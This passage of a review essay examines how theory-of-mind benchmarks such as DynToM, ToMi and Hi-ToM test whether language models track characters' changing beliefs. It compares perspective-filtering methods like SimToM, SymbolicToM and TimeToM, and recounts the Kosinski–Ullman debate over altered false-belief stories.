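Xiao and colleagues also made longer stories and found that GPT-4o had particular trouble with changes in the middle. In stories with seven scenes, it correctly answered 56% of questions about the first change, but only 26% of those about the change from the third scene to the fourth. When the researchers cut everything after the fourth scene, accuracy on the latter questions rose to 47%. In the standard five-scene stories, removing the last scene raised scores by only 1 to 3 points.

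The researchers attribute this to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poor use of information from the middle of a long text. But in the seven-scene stories, GPT-4o also scored 26% on the change from the fifth scene to the sixth and 34% on the last change, so its accuracy hardly recovered towards the end. Interference from later scenes would also explain why cutting them helped, as would recency, because the cut moved the relevant scenes to the end of the text. Replacing the later scenes with equally long ones about other people would help separate these explanations.

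### Wrong states and wrong comparisons

To say how John's belief changed, a model has to identify his belief in each scene and compare the two. Xiao and colleagues therefore grouped each question about a change with the simpler questions it depends on, and sorted GPT-4o's answers into four types. The ranges cover beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions.

| Simpler questions | Question about the change | Share of groups (%) |
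|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | 13–17 |
| All right | Wrong | 13–18 |
| At least one wrong | Right | 8–16 |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | 50–58 |

Even when GPT-4o got all the simpler questions right, it answered the question about the change correctly only about half the time, so it had some difficulty with the comparison itself. In most failures, it also got at least one simpler question wrong, which seems to suggest that it often had the states wrong to begin with.

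This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's other scores. It correctly named the character's action in 95.1% of scenes, so it should have got both scenes right in about 90% of pairs. But it got all the simpler questions right in at most 35% of the groups. The groups must have included harder questions than the two about states, so we can't tell from the table how many errors began with a wrong state.

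In October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* gave three small models a table with the correct states for all five scenes, which should have left them only the comparison to make. In another test, it gave them four answered questions instead of the table, either about the same story or about other stories.

| Help given | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | GPT-oss-20B (%) |
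|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 19.7 | 13.0 |
| Correct states for every scene | 42.2 | 22.0 | 14.5 |
| Four answered questions about other stories | 39.2 | 30.4 | 13.6 |
| Up to four answered questions about the same story | 39.9 | 32.6 | 13.3 |

The correct states helped surprisingly little, even though about seven in ten questions were about changes, the only kind they could help with. They raised Llama's score by 2 points, while examples from other stories raised it by 11. Those examples contained nothing about the characters in question, so they could only have shown the model what kind of answer was expected.

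### How much the answer format matters

The scoring method may also have kept these numbers low. The researchers added up the log-probabilities of the words in each option and took the option with the highest total as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one. This total tends to put longer options at a disadvantage. GPT-oss-20B, which is designed to reason before it answers, couldn't do so in the basic condition and scored 13.0%, about what guessing would give.

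The original 2025 test had a different formatting problem. Some questions have options from a to p, but the prompt asks for answers in a structured format and describes the choices as "a, b, c or d". A model that followed this literally could not choose any of the other twelve options. The smallest version of DeepSeek-V2 scored 7.2% overall and did worse than guessing on questions about a single scene, which suggests that it often failed to produce usable answers. Scores like this lower the ten-model average of 33.0% but are a poor measure of how well models follow changes of mind.

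### A system that models a character's inner life

A much higher score on DynToM came in October 2026 from Wang and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Large Language Models*. Their system, a "mental world model", reached 96.48% on 1,420 questions from 20 of the 1,100 stories. Despite the paper's title, it uses language models for most of the work, but makes them go through each event in a fixed order:

1. It separates what happened from what the character did, and extracts the observable facts.
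2. It proposes several ways the character might interpret the event and usually keeps at most three. Each interpretation combines an attachment to a self-image or relationship with a settled view of people or rules.
3. For each interpretation, it works out the character's thoughts and gives scores to 40 mental factors.
4. It weights the interpretations by probability, combines the results and predicts what the character will do.

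The probability of interpretation j is

P(j) = I_j D_j g_j / Σ_k I_k D_k g_k,

where I and D are the system's confidence in the two parts of the interpretation and g measures how well they fit the event. When Beverly praises John, for instance, the system might give a high probability to "she respects me" and a low one to "she is only being polite".

Earlier events affect later ones in two ways. The system retrieves up to five past interpretations that bear on the new event, and it mixes earlier mental states into the current one:

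M_final = (1 − λ) M_event + λ M_history.

The weight λ never exceeds 0.5, so the past can't count for more than the present. The system also stores each event's original state before mixing, so a later change of mind doesn't overwrite the earlier record.

Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 84.35% on the same questions without any of this machinery. The difference seems to come entirely from the "why" questions, on which Wang and Tong's system scored 97.50% and Gemini 43.75%. These percentages are consistent with 320 "why" questions, or 16 per story, which is one for each of the four kinds of state at each of the four changes. If so, both systems answered about 96% of the other 1,100 questions correctly.

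The "why" questions are also the ones most affected by how DynToM words its answers. In one story, a student called Melissa becomes more hopeful after her friend Jerry encourages her, and the question is why her emotion changed. The official answer is the option that mentions emotions, "Positive interaction with Jerry affects her emotions." The option "Jerry's conversation influences her belief" is marked wrong, although the story explains that her new belief made her feel better. A system that keeps beliefs, emotions and intentions apart may find such answers more easily without understanding Melissa any better. Giving Gemini a few answered "why" questions from other stories would show how much of the gap comes from this wording convention.

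Wang and Tong also removed parts of their system to see which mattered, but they tested this on their own event sequences, not on DynToM. To measure what the added structure contributes to performance on DynToM, they would need to run the same underlying language model on it with and without that structure.

Gemini's result may matter more for superseded beliefs. About 400 of the 1,420 questions ask about a state in a single scene, usually one that later changes. Even if all of Gemini's errors outside the "why" questions had been on these 400, it would have answered nearly 90% of them correctly. A general-purpose model of 2026 can therefore usually answer questions about what a character believed in an earlier scene correctly, at least when the question names the scene.

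## Methods that restrict a model to the actor's view

Before asking the question, some methods, such as PercepToM, delete what the actor did not witness. Others have a program keep a separate record of what each actor believes.

The story of the key is a useful test for all of these methods. Anna and Ben see a key put in a drawer, and Ben leaves. Anna moves the key to a jar and closes the jar. Ben comes back, and then Anna leaves. Ben finds the key and moves it to a bag. At the end, Anna believes the key is in the jar and thinks Ben believes it is in the drawer.

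### SimToM: rewriting the story

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, introduced SimToM. They based it on simulation theory, which holds that people work out what others think by imagining themselves in their place. The method takes a story, a question and an actor's name, and calls the model twice:

1. The model reads the story and writes out only the events the actor knows about.
2. The model reads only this shorter story, is told that it is the actor, and answers the question.

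For Anna, the first call should keep events 1 to 5. After those events the key is in the jar, so the second call only has to report that location.

Wilf and colleagues tested the method on ToMi in 2023, giving the model two places to choose from.

| GPT-4 on ToMi (%) | First-order, true belief | First-order, false belief | Second-order, true belief | Second-order, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
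| Plain question | 99.5 | 2 | 82 | 49 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.5 | 63 | 39 | 85.5 |
| SimToM | 92.5 | 95 | 71 | 80.5 |

When asked a plain question about a first-order belief, GPT-4 almost always named the object's current location, regardless of what the actor had seen. SimToM nearly eliminated this error. On BigToM, SimToM made no real difference to GPT-4's score, which was already 95.5% with step-by-step reasoning.

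The method usually fails in the first call. If the model leaves out event 3, Anna's version has the key in the drawer, and the second call cannot correct this. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 81% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly with its own filtered stories and 96% with stories that people had filtered, so most of its remaining errors on these questions came from bad filtering.

Even a careful filter can only remove sentences from a story, so it can't add what a character learns without being told. Suppose the jar is open, so that Ben sees the key in it when he comes back. The filter still removes event 3, the only sentence so far that puts the key in the jar, because Ben missed it, and this leaves the key in the drawer. Outside the benchmarks, the model may have to add what a person thinks. When Wilf and colleagues tried 30 questions about real-life situations, GPT-3.5 sometimes inferred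 a person's thoughts sensibly and sometimes made them up, in one case inventing an entire premise.

Second-order questions cause a different problem. On ToMi, SimToM's code takes the third word of the question as the actor's name. For "Where does Anna think Ben searches for the key?" that is Anna, so the filter keeps events 1 to 5. The model must still notice that Ben was away for event 3, which is an ordinary false-belief problem with the misleading sentence left in. Filtering for Ben instead would keep events 6 and 7, which Anna doesn't know about, and lead the model to answer "the bag". This may be why SimToM helped much less with second-order questions.

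### SymbolicToM: a graph for each belief

Sclar and colleagues introduced SymbolicToM earlier in 2023, in the same paper where they pointed out ToMi's ambiguous containers. It takes a story and a question and builds a graph of the world, in which relations such as "is in" connect people, objects and places. It also builds a graph for each belief a question might be about, which here means what Anna believes, what Ben believes, what Anna thinks Ben believes, and what Ben thinks Anna believes.

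The program goes through the story one sentence at a time. At event 3 it does the following:

1. A small model looks for relations in the world graph that the new sentence contradicts, and finds that the key is in the drawer.
2. A language model states the result of the event, "The key is in the jar", and another tool turns this into a new relation.
3. The program looks for witnesses, meaning everyone whom the graph connects to the new relation. Ben has left the room, so it finds only Anna.
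4. The program replaces the old relation with the new one in the world graph and in every belief graph whose actors all witnessed the event.

Anna's graph now shows the key in the jar. The graph of what Anna thinks Ben believes still shows it in the drawer, because Ben did not see the move. To answer a question about that belief, the program retrieves the sentences the graph is based on and asks the language model "Where is the key?", so the model does not have to answer a question about beliefs.

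This story takes eight calls to the language model, one for each of its seven sentences and one for the question. The small model must also compare each sentence with every relation in the world graph. Once the graphs exist, each further question takes only one call.

In May 2023, GPT-4's average accuracy on ToMi rose from 78% to 96% on first-order questions and from 50% to 93.5% on second-order ones. On three sets of altered stories that a model trained on ToMi had failed on, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 58%, 62% and 97% to 100% on all three.

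But SymbolicToM would get the story of the key wrong at event 4. When someone enters a room, the program adds everything the world graph contains about that room to that person's beliefs, including the key in the closed jar. It makes the same change to what Anna thinks Ben believes, since she is there too. The final answer to the second-order question would then be "jar" instead of "drawer". The program's rule for entering a room suits benchmarks in which anyone who enters sees where everything is.

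The method also depends on recognising what each sentence changes. ToMi has only six kinds of sentence, each with fixed wording. When Sclar and colleagues reworded them, for instance replacing "moved" with "stowed" or "conveyed", the tools made more mistakes both adding and deleting relations, but the method still improved accuracy on belief questions considerably. Wilf and colleagues doubt that the method would be easy to apply to more natural stories like BigToM's.

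The graphs may also lose historical information, as Chen and colleagues point out. Once Ben has moved the key to the bag, his graph no longer shows that he once thought it was in the drawer, so it is of little use for questions about his earlier beliefs. The number of graphs also grows quickly. Fourth-order questions about five actors would require 5⁴ = 625 graphs, unless the program reads the question first and builds only the graph it needs.

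### TimeToM: finding the moments two actors share

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeToM*, keep the history by giving every sentence a time. Their method also takes a story and a question:

1. The model numbers the events t₁, t₂ and so on.
2. For each actor, the model lists the events that actor is aware of, with their times. This list is the actor's *belief chain*.
3. For a first-order question, the model removes entrances and exits from the actor's chain, then answers from what remains.
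4. For a second-order question, the model answers from the first actor's full chain. A program then finds the times that both actors' chains share, and the model answers again from those events alone. Finally, it sees both answers and chooses one.

The full chain is necessary in step 4 because a second-order question depends on the exits. Without event 2, nothing would show that Ben missed the move. In the story of the key, the shared times are

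{1, 2, 3, 4, 5} ∩ {1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7} = {1, 2, 4, 5}.

In these events, the key is only ever in the drawer, which is the right answer. If the model builds chains only for the actors in the question, a first-order question takes four calls and a second-order question takes six.

On the same ToMi questions that Wilf and colleagues used, GPT-4 scored 94.5% on second-order beliefs with TimeToM, compared with 75.75% with SimToM and 65.5% with a plain question. On first-order beliefs, it scored 95.5% with TimeToM, slightly above its 93.75% with SimToM. TimeToM also raised GPT-4's result on a joint score for FANToM from 8.7% to 41.7%.

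Numbering the sentences, without the other steps, raised the overall ToMi score of Llama-2-7b-chat from 44.5% to 58.8%, but its false-belief score rose only from 28.25% to 30%. The numbering seems to have helped this small model follow the facts of the story more than the characters' beliefs.

TimeToM fails when a belief chain is wrong, and a second-order question needs two correct chains. GPT-3.5 answered 65% of these questions correctly using the first actor's chain, 69% using the shared events, and 72% after considering both answers. GPT-4, which built better chains, scored 79%, 96% and 95%, so considering both answers did not improve on using the shared events.

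The method also assumes that when two actors witness the same event, each knows that the other saw it. This assumption fails in Bolander's story of a boy who secretly watches a girl move his chocolate. Because both witness the move, TimeToM would treat it as a shared event and infer that she thinks he knows about it.

### Building one view inside another

A more recent method, RecToM (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Perspective*), first builds Anna's view of the story and then builds Ben's view using only what is in hers, rather than comparing what the two really saw. Events 6 and 7 are missing from Anna's view, so they can't affect what she thinks Ben believes. Where an actor misses something, the method carries forward the last state they knew of, as the update rule does. The question then becomes "Where is the key?" in the innermost view.

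Lei and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 reached 100% on Hi-ToM with this method, and that it outperformed SimToM and TimeToM on Hi-ToM, BigToM and FANToM. In 2023, GPT-4 scored just under 60% on Hi-ToM without such a method, but part of the difference must come from three years of improvements in the models.

The method needs rules for what each actor can observe, which the researchers write separately for each benchmark. Under the rules for Hi-ToM, anyone in a room knows the complete state of the world at that moment. In the story of the key, these rules would let Ben see into the closed jar at event 4, as in SymbolicToM. Closed containers would need a different rule.

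### Whether reasoning first does the same work

A model that reasons before it answers could work out what the actor missed and then ignore it. When Wilf and colleagues replaced SimToM's filtering call with a request to reason step by step in 2023, GPT-3.5's score on ToMi's false-belief questions fell from 81% to 32%.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested models trained to reason at length. They compared nine models on Hi-ToM and two broader benchmarks, ToMATO and ToMBench. ToMATO uses conversations between characters played by language models, and ToMBench covers beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge.

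| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Hi-ToM (%) | ToMATO (%) | ToMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

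Reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMBench and worse in every comparison on ToMATO. Only the two Qwen rows compare the same model with and without reasoning. The other rows compare different models from the same company, so other differences in training could also affect the results.

Gong and colleagues conclude that on ToMBench reasoning helps with beliefs and intentions, and that its advantage disappears for desires. Their scores support this for beliefs, where the reasoning model scored higher in all five comparisons and Qwen3-8B improved by 18 points. For intentions it scored higher in only three, by at most 1.5 points, compared with three for desires and all five for emotions. On ToMATO, however, the reasoning model scored lower on belief questions in every comparison.

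Gong and colleagues also found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on Hi-ToM. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest, while effort made little difference on the other two benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to Hi-ToM clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The researchers interpret this as a "collapse", in which a model abandons the right answer after reasoning for too long.

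A simpler explanation is that some of R1's long failures may have hit the output limit before reaching an answer. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about 8,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% instead of 48.1% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. The drop in o3's accuracy could have the same cause if its hidden reasoning counted towards the limit. Repeating the tests with a much higher limit would show whether long reasoning itself lowers accuracy.

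Removing the answer options from Hi-ToM raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%. The same change raised Qwen3-8B's score by 15 points with reasoning on and lowered it by 5 points with reasoning off. In the reasoning that Gong and colleagues inspected, models often looked for reasons to pick one of the options instead of following the events.

They sorted the other mistakes in the models' written reasoning into five classes:

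- **Evidence grounding:** the model chooses an answer that nothing in the story supports.
- **State tracking:** the model gets the order of events wrong, or who could observe them.
- **Perspective attribution:** the model answers for the wrong person, or from its own knowledge.
- **Discourse misinterpretation:** the model treats a character's claim as a fact that everyone now knows.
- **Commonsense and causal errors:** the model forces the story into a familiar pattern, such as a negotiation, or invents a cause.

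In their example of a state-tracking error, the model correctly notes where the last move put an object but concludes that a character called Owen believes it is there, although Owen had left before that move. The mistake is about whether Owen witnessed the move, so a filter that removed what he missed would prevent it. But the researchers don't report how common each class of error is, so it isn't clear how many errors a filter could prevent.

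de Haan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in January 2026. In their tests, reasoning models coped better with reworded prompts and altered stories. They used short tests from psychology and new variations on Ullman's altered stories, with models that included GPT-5 and Claude. Such stories leave less to keep track of than Hi-ToM's, so reasoning could help with one and not the other. They also think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding the right answer without giving them a new kind of theory of mind. On that point the two papers don't conflict.

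### What a gain from filtering proves

If a filter raises a model's score, the filter is probably doing something the model did badly. But it may also supply part of the answer. SimToM's instructions for ToMi state that a character in a room knows everything that happens there, including where the objects are, and no longer knows what happens there after leaving. These are most of the rules that a model is supposed to have learned before it takes a perspective-taking test.

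Wilf and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-3.5 the same rules without the filter.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo on ToMi (%) | True belief | False belief | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 54.25 | 67.25 | 21.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.5 | 34 | 11.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with the rules | 48 | 78.75 | 26.75 |
| SimToM | 51 | 81 | 32 |

The SimToM paper concludes that the rules don't inflate SimToM's advantage, since adding them to the other prompts changed overall accuracy very little. But overall accuracy changed little because two large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. With the rules, step-by-step reasoning gave almost the same pattern of answers as SimToM. Measured by sensitivity to what the actor saw, the rules account for about three-quarters of SimToM's advantage over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The paper reports this check only for GPT-3.5,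 so the rules' share of GPT-4's much larger gain is unknown.

SymbolicToM can reveal even more of the answer, because the text it passes to the model often mentions only one container, and the model can answer correctly by naming it. GPT-4's accuracy on third-order questions rose from 26% to 100% with SymbolicToM, even though the graphs were only two levels deep. In six of the eight questions about each story, the right answer was the object's first location. Sclar and colleagues suggest that the graphs helped by keeping models from attending to parts of the story that the characters couldn't know about.

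SimToM's results are more informative about the model's own abilities, because the same model does both the filtering and the answering. GPT-4's score on first-order false beliefs rose from 2% to 95%, so it must have been able to work out what the actor knew, at least when given the rules. But it didn't use that knowledge unaided while the rest of the story was still visible. GPT-3.5 had a similar problem. When Wilf and colleagues put both steps into a single prompt that included the full story, its false-belief score was 59% instead of 81%.

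*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* uses a version of SimToM in which the second call still includes the original story, along with the model's notes on what the actor knows and an instruction to use only those notes. Researchers could compare this version with standard SimToM, using identical notes and rules, to measure how much of the gain comes from removing the text.

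## Whether a correct answer shows that beliefs were tracked

A model that predicts Sally will look in the basket may have inferred what she believes, or it may have recognised the story. Psychologists have argued about this since February 2023, when Michal Kosinski of Stanford University suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models without anyone building it in. Tomer Ullman of Harvard University published a rebuttal the same month.

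### Kosinski's items and scoring rule

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reasons that text is full of characters with differing beliefs, so being able to infer those beliefs would help a model learning to predict text. He tested 11 models on 40 tasks. In half of them, something moves while a character is away, as in Sally's story. In the other half, a container has a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag (popcorn) and another about what she tells a friend she has found (chocolate). Sam's belief was never true, so it is false but not outdated. Only the tasks in which something moves involve outdated beliefs.

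Each task also has three true-belief controls. In the bag task, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag and she believes it. In the other kind of task, the character watches the move, hears about it, or comes back to find the object where it was. Kosinski also reversed the false-belief version and its three controls, for instance by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate, which made eight versions of each task. A model solved a task only if it completed both sentences correctly in all eight. A model that always got the facts right but picked each belief at random from the two options would solve one task in 256.

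GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in June 2023, which Kosinski compares to the average performance of six-year-olds. It solved 90% of the label tasks but only 60% of the tasks about a change the character missed. The comparison with children is loose and, if anything, unfair to GPT-4, which had to give 16 right answers in a row to pass a task when the children did not.

The controls greatly lowered the score of an older model, davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the study, which had no controls. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell less, from 95% to 75%.

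Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two kinds of task, and suggests that both depend on a single ability. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the models date from 2018 to 2023 and most of them solved few tasks or none. Any two skills that improved over those years would correlate strongly.

### Ullman's transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two stories from the first version of the study and made small changes that should alter the answer. In one, the bag is made of transparent plastic, and the story adds that you can see what is inside. The label still says "chocolate", and Sam reads it. Under the update rule, Sam now witnesses what the bag contains, so she should believe it is popcorn. Davinci-003 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as Sam's belief when the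 bag was opaque and 95% when it was transparent.

In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box while John is out.

| Ullman's change | Probability of the wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam can't read | 98 |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her what is in the bag | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |
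| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 |
| The cat is on top of the containers, not inside | 97 |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 |

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then completely fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

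Kosinski replied in a later version of his study that a few chosen examples don't show how often a model fails. He added that a failure may have nothing to do with theory of mind, since the model may not understand transparency. He compared this to disadvantaged children who failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, answered the first point by applying Ullman's changes to the rest of Kosinski's original stories. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from his owner.) GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the unaltered stories about a moved object, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on top of them. The older model davinci-002 scored 67% and 71% on these alterations, respectively. Each score comes from a handful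 of stories, but OpenAI's models had evidently become better at the classic story and worse at some stories that resemble it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest this may come from what people choose to write down. A character who is right about something obvious makes a dull story, so a model trained on human writing may learn to expect a mistake. Further training to be helpful may also lead a model to treat every detail as important, including a label that no longer matters.

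### A rule that would produce both results

GPT-4 did well on Kosinski's controls and badly on Ullman's alterations. A reader could produce both results by assuming that Sam believes the label unless the story states that she looked inside the bag or that somebody told her about it.

| Version of Sam's story | Right answer | Reader who always names the label | Reader who makes the two exceptions |
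|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Sam looks inside first | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| The label is correct | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Her cousin tells her | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Transparent bag | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |

A reader who makes the two exceptions would solve Kosinski's task and fail Ullman's. GPT-4 came close to this pattern. It solved 90% of the label tasks but correctly answered only about 20% of the questions about transparent containers.

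Such a reader takes Sam's access to the bag's contents into account when the story spells it out, but can't infer it from a description of the bag. Kosinski's and Ullman's findings are therefore compatible, and much of their disagreement is about whether a reader who can't make that inference has theory of mind.

### Which inference was missing

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) supplied the inferences that models might be missing, one at a time. It used 14 stories and ran each version of each story 20 times. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. A model that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

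| What the story adds | GPT-4's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40 |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27 |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56 |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90 |

Explaining that people can see into the container made no difference, so a poor grasp of the word "transparent" probably wasn't the main problem. GPT-4 improved when the story had Anna first look at the contents and then recognise what she saw. GPT-3.5 improved too, but only to 54%.

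Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because their additions did not make the stories more similar to the classic ones. They also conclude that its theory of mind was not robust, since a person would infer, without being told, that Anna recognises the ice cream.

The 90% score shows that GPT-4 could depart from the classic script, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 could work out a belief. Once the story mentions that Anna recognises what is inside, the reader only has to report the contents. The 40% score is more informative, because GPT-4 still usually got the answer wrong when it had the information that Anna had looked at a transparent container.

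### People fail some altered stories too

Ullman assumed that his alterations wouldn't matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tried the alterations on 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The GPT models did poorly, as before, but people also failed half of the alterations. The models still did significantly worse than people, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*.

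Many people would not meet the strictest standard in the debate, which is Shapira and colleagues' view that a model doesn't have theory of mind in general if it fails even one theory-of-mind task. A fairer test would compare models with people on each altered story.

Strachan and colleagues found that people and models made almost no mistakes on ordinary false-belief stories, even new ones, so the models weren't just recalling published stories. But the true-belief control was weak. In the control, the second character moves a different object, so the first character's object stays where it was. The right answer is therefore the original place in both versions, and a reader who always names it would get a perfect score. Two of Kosinski's three controls avoid this problem because they reverse the answer.

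Another of their tests shows that a score can be misleadingly high or low. In one story, Lisa visits her friend Jill and calls the curtains horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew they were new. The right answer was no for every story. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did better than people, but GPT-4 did worse, mostly because it answered that there wasn't enough information in the story. When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa was *more likely* to have known or not, GPT-4 got every story right.

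The researchers then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, and neutral versions that gave no hint either way. GPT-4's answers changed accordingly, but Llama's did not differ reliably between these two versions. Llama's high score seems to have come from a tendency to assume that the speaker didn't know, and GPT-4's low score from excessive caution.

### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

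Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by theory of mind. Suppose someone sees an action A and infers the mental state M behind it, using some mental procedure f:

M = f(A).

A model sees the same action and produces M′ = f′(A). Researchers can ask whether M′ = M, meaning that the model gives the same answer as a person, or whether f′ = f, meaning that it reaches its answer in the same way. Most of the positive findings concern the first question. Studies with altered stories are mostly meant to answer the second, which Hu and colleagues consider more important.

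They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but the test might still be a good one for animals. Ullman had argued in 2023 that theory-of-mind tests can likewise be valid for children even if a machine can pass them in some other way.

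However, requiring f′ = f is hard to apply and stricter than necessary. It is hard to apply because psychologists don't agree on what f is. People may reason from a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go directly from visible cues to a mental state. It is stricter than necessary because a system can track beliefs without working like a person, as the program that generates ToMi's stories does by recording what every character believes. For a model to track Sally's belief, its answer has to depend on a record of what she had access to, whether or not people keep such records the same way. The signal for outdated records that Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B could be part of such a record, even though the model also uses it for photographs and computer code.

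Hu and colleagues also warn that altered stories test more than theory of mind, because they are often longer and may require knowledge of materials or physics. This is a change of emphasis for Ullman, who in 2023 thought the simplest explanation of the failures was that models had nothing like theory of mind. The wording of a story can also mislead. In one story by Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive is "confusingly" labelled as containing video files. That word suggests that somebody will be confused, although the engineer's boss has told her to ignore the label.

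Ordinary stories can also be too easy. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. Reversing the two places, as Kosinski did with his stories, would reveal this, because the model would still predict the kitchen even though Anne left the fork in the bedroom.

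Riemer and colleagues (2025) also distinguish between predicting what someone will do and adapting to it. A correct answer about where Sally will look is evidence only of prediction.

### Familiar stories and deliberate training

Kosinski took precautions against memorisation. A research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models learned from text collected before September 2021. The models could still have learned from the many older stories of the same kind. Kosinski considers this part of his argument, since children also seem to develop theory of mind by encountering stories and situations in which people have different beliefs.

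Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, reply that companies may have specifically trained their models on such tasks, which would explain why scores rose so suddenly. They predict that a model trained this way would attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story resembles the test, even if the container is transparent. GPT-4 made this error, but Shapira and colleagues' explanation, that writers rarely describe unsurprising beliefs, also predicts it, so the error doesn't show that anyone trained GPT-4 on these tasks. Pang and colleagues call for tests in which the structure of the story is new, as well as the names and objects.

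Memorisation is a greater concern with newer models. Kosinski's and Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, and Ullman apologised in a footnote for making it easier for future models to pass. Hu and colleagues call the problem "training away". A company could keep correcting individual failures without the model ever learning a general method, much as someone could add entries to a multiplication table without learning to multiply. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models, which stay the same after release, though the stories must still be newer than the model.

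Using models to mark the answers creates another problem. The ToMChallenges benchmark uses GPT-4 as a marker, and Chen and colleagues point out that the marking may depend on GPT-4's own theory of mind. If the marker makes the same mistake as the model being tested, it will mark the wrong answer as right. Multiple-choice questions avoid this but don't show how the model chose. OmniToM showed that a model can answer every question about a story correctly while wrongly treating a character as aware of an event they missed.

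### How newer models do

The failures of 2023 are a poor guide to current models. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) write that models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many standard tests but still fail after simple changes. The studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024. In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than others on new variations of Ullman's stories. There seems to be no published test of the leading models of late 2026 on his eight original stories, and a high score would prove little because those stories are now so widely available.

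*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on a much wider range of abilities. It has more than 8,000 items in two languages, covering 46 kinds of task, and 49 people checked the items. Performance was very uneven, and some abilities remained difficult. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses also suggested that the models' abilities may be organised differently from people's.

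These results weaken the case for the single ability that Kosinski proposed. In people, success on one theory-of-mind task is some evidence of ability on others. If that is less true of models, a high score on false-belief stories may be good evidence of how well a model handles false beliefs but weak evidence of how well it understands hints or intentions.

### What would count as evidence of tracking

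*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends that researchers define an ability before testing it and specify how behaviour should change when they vary the task. The update rule already does this for beliefs. It requires the model's answer to change when the actor's access to the relevant fact changes, and to stay the same when it doesn't.

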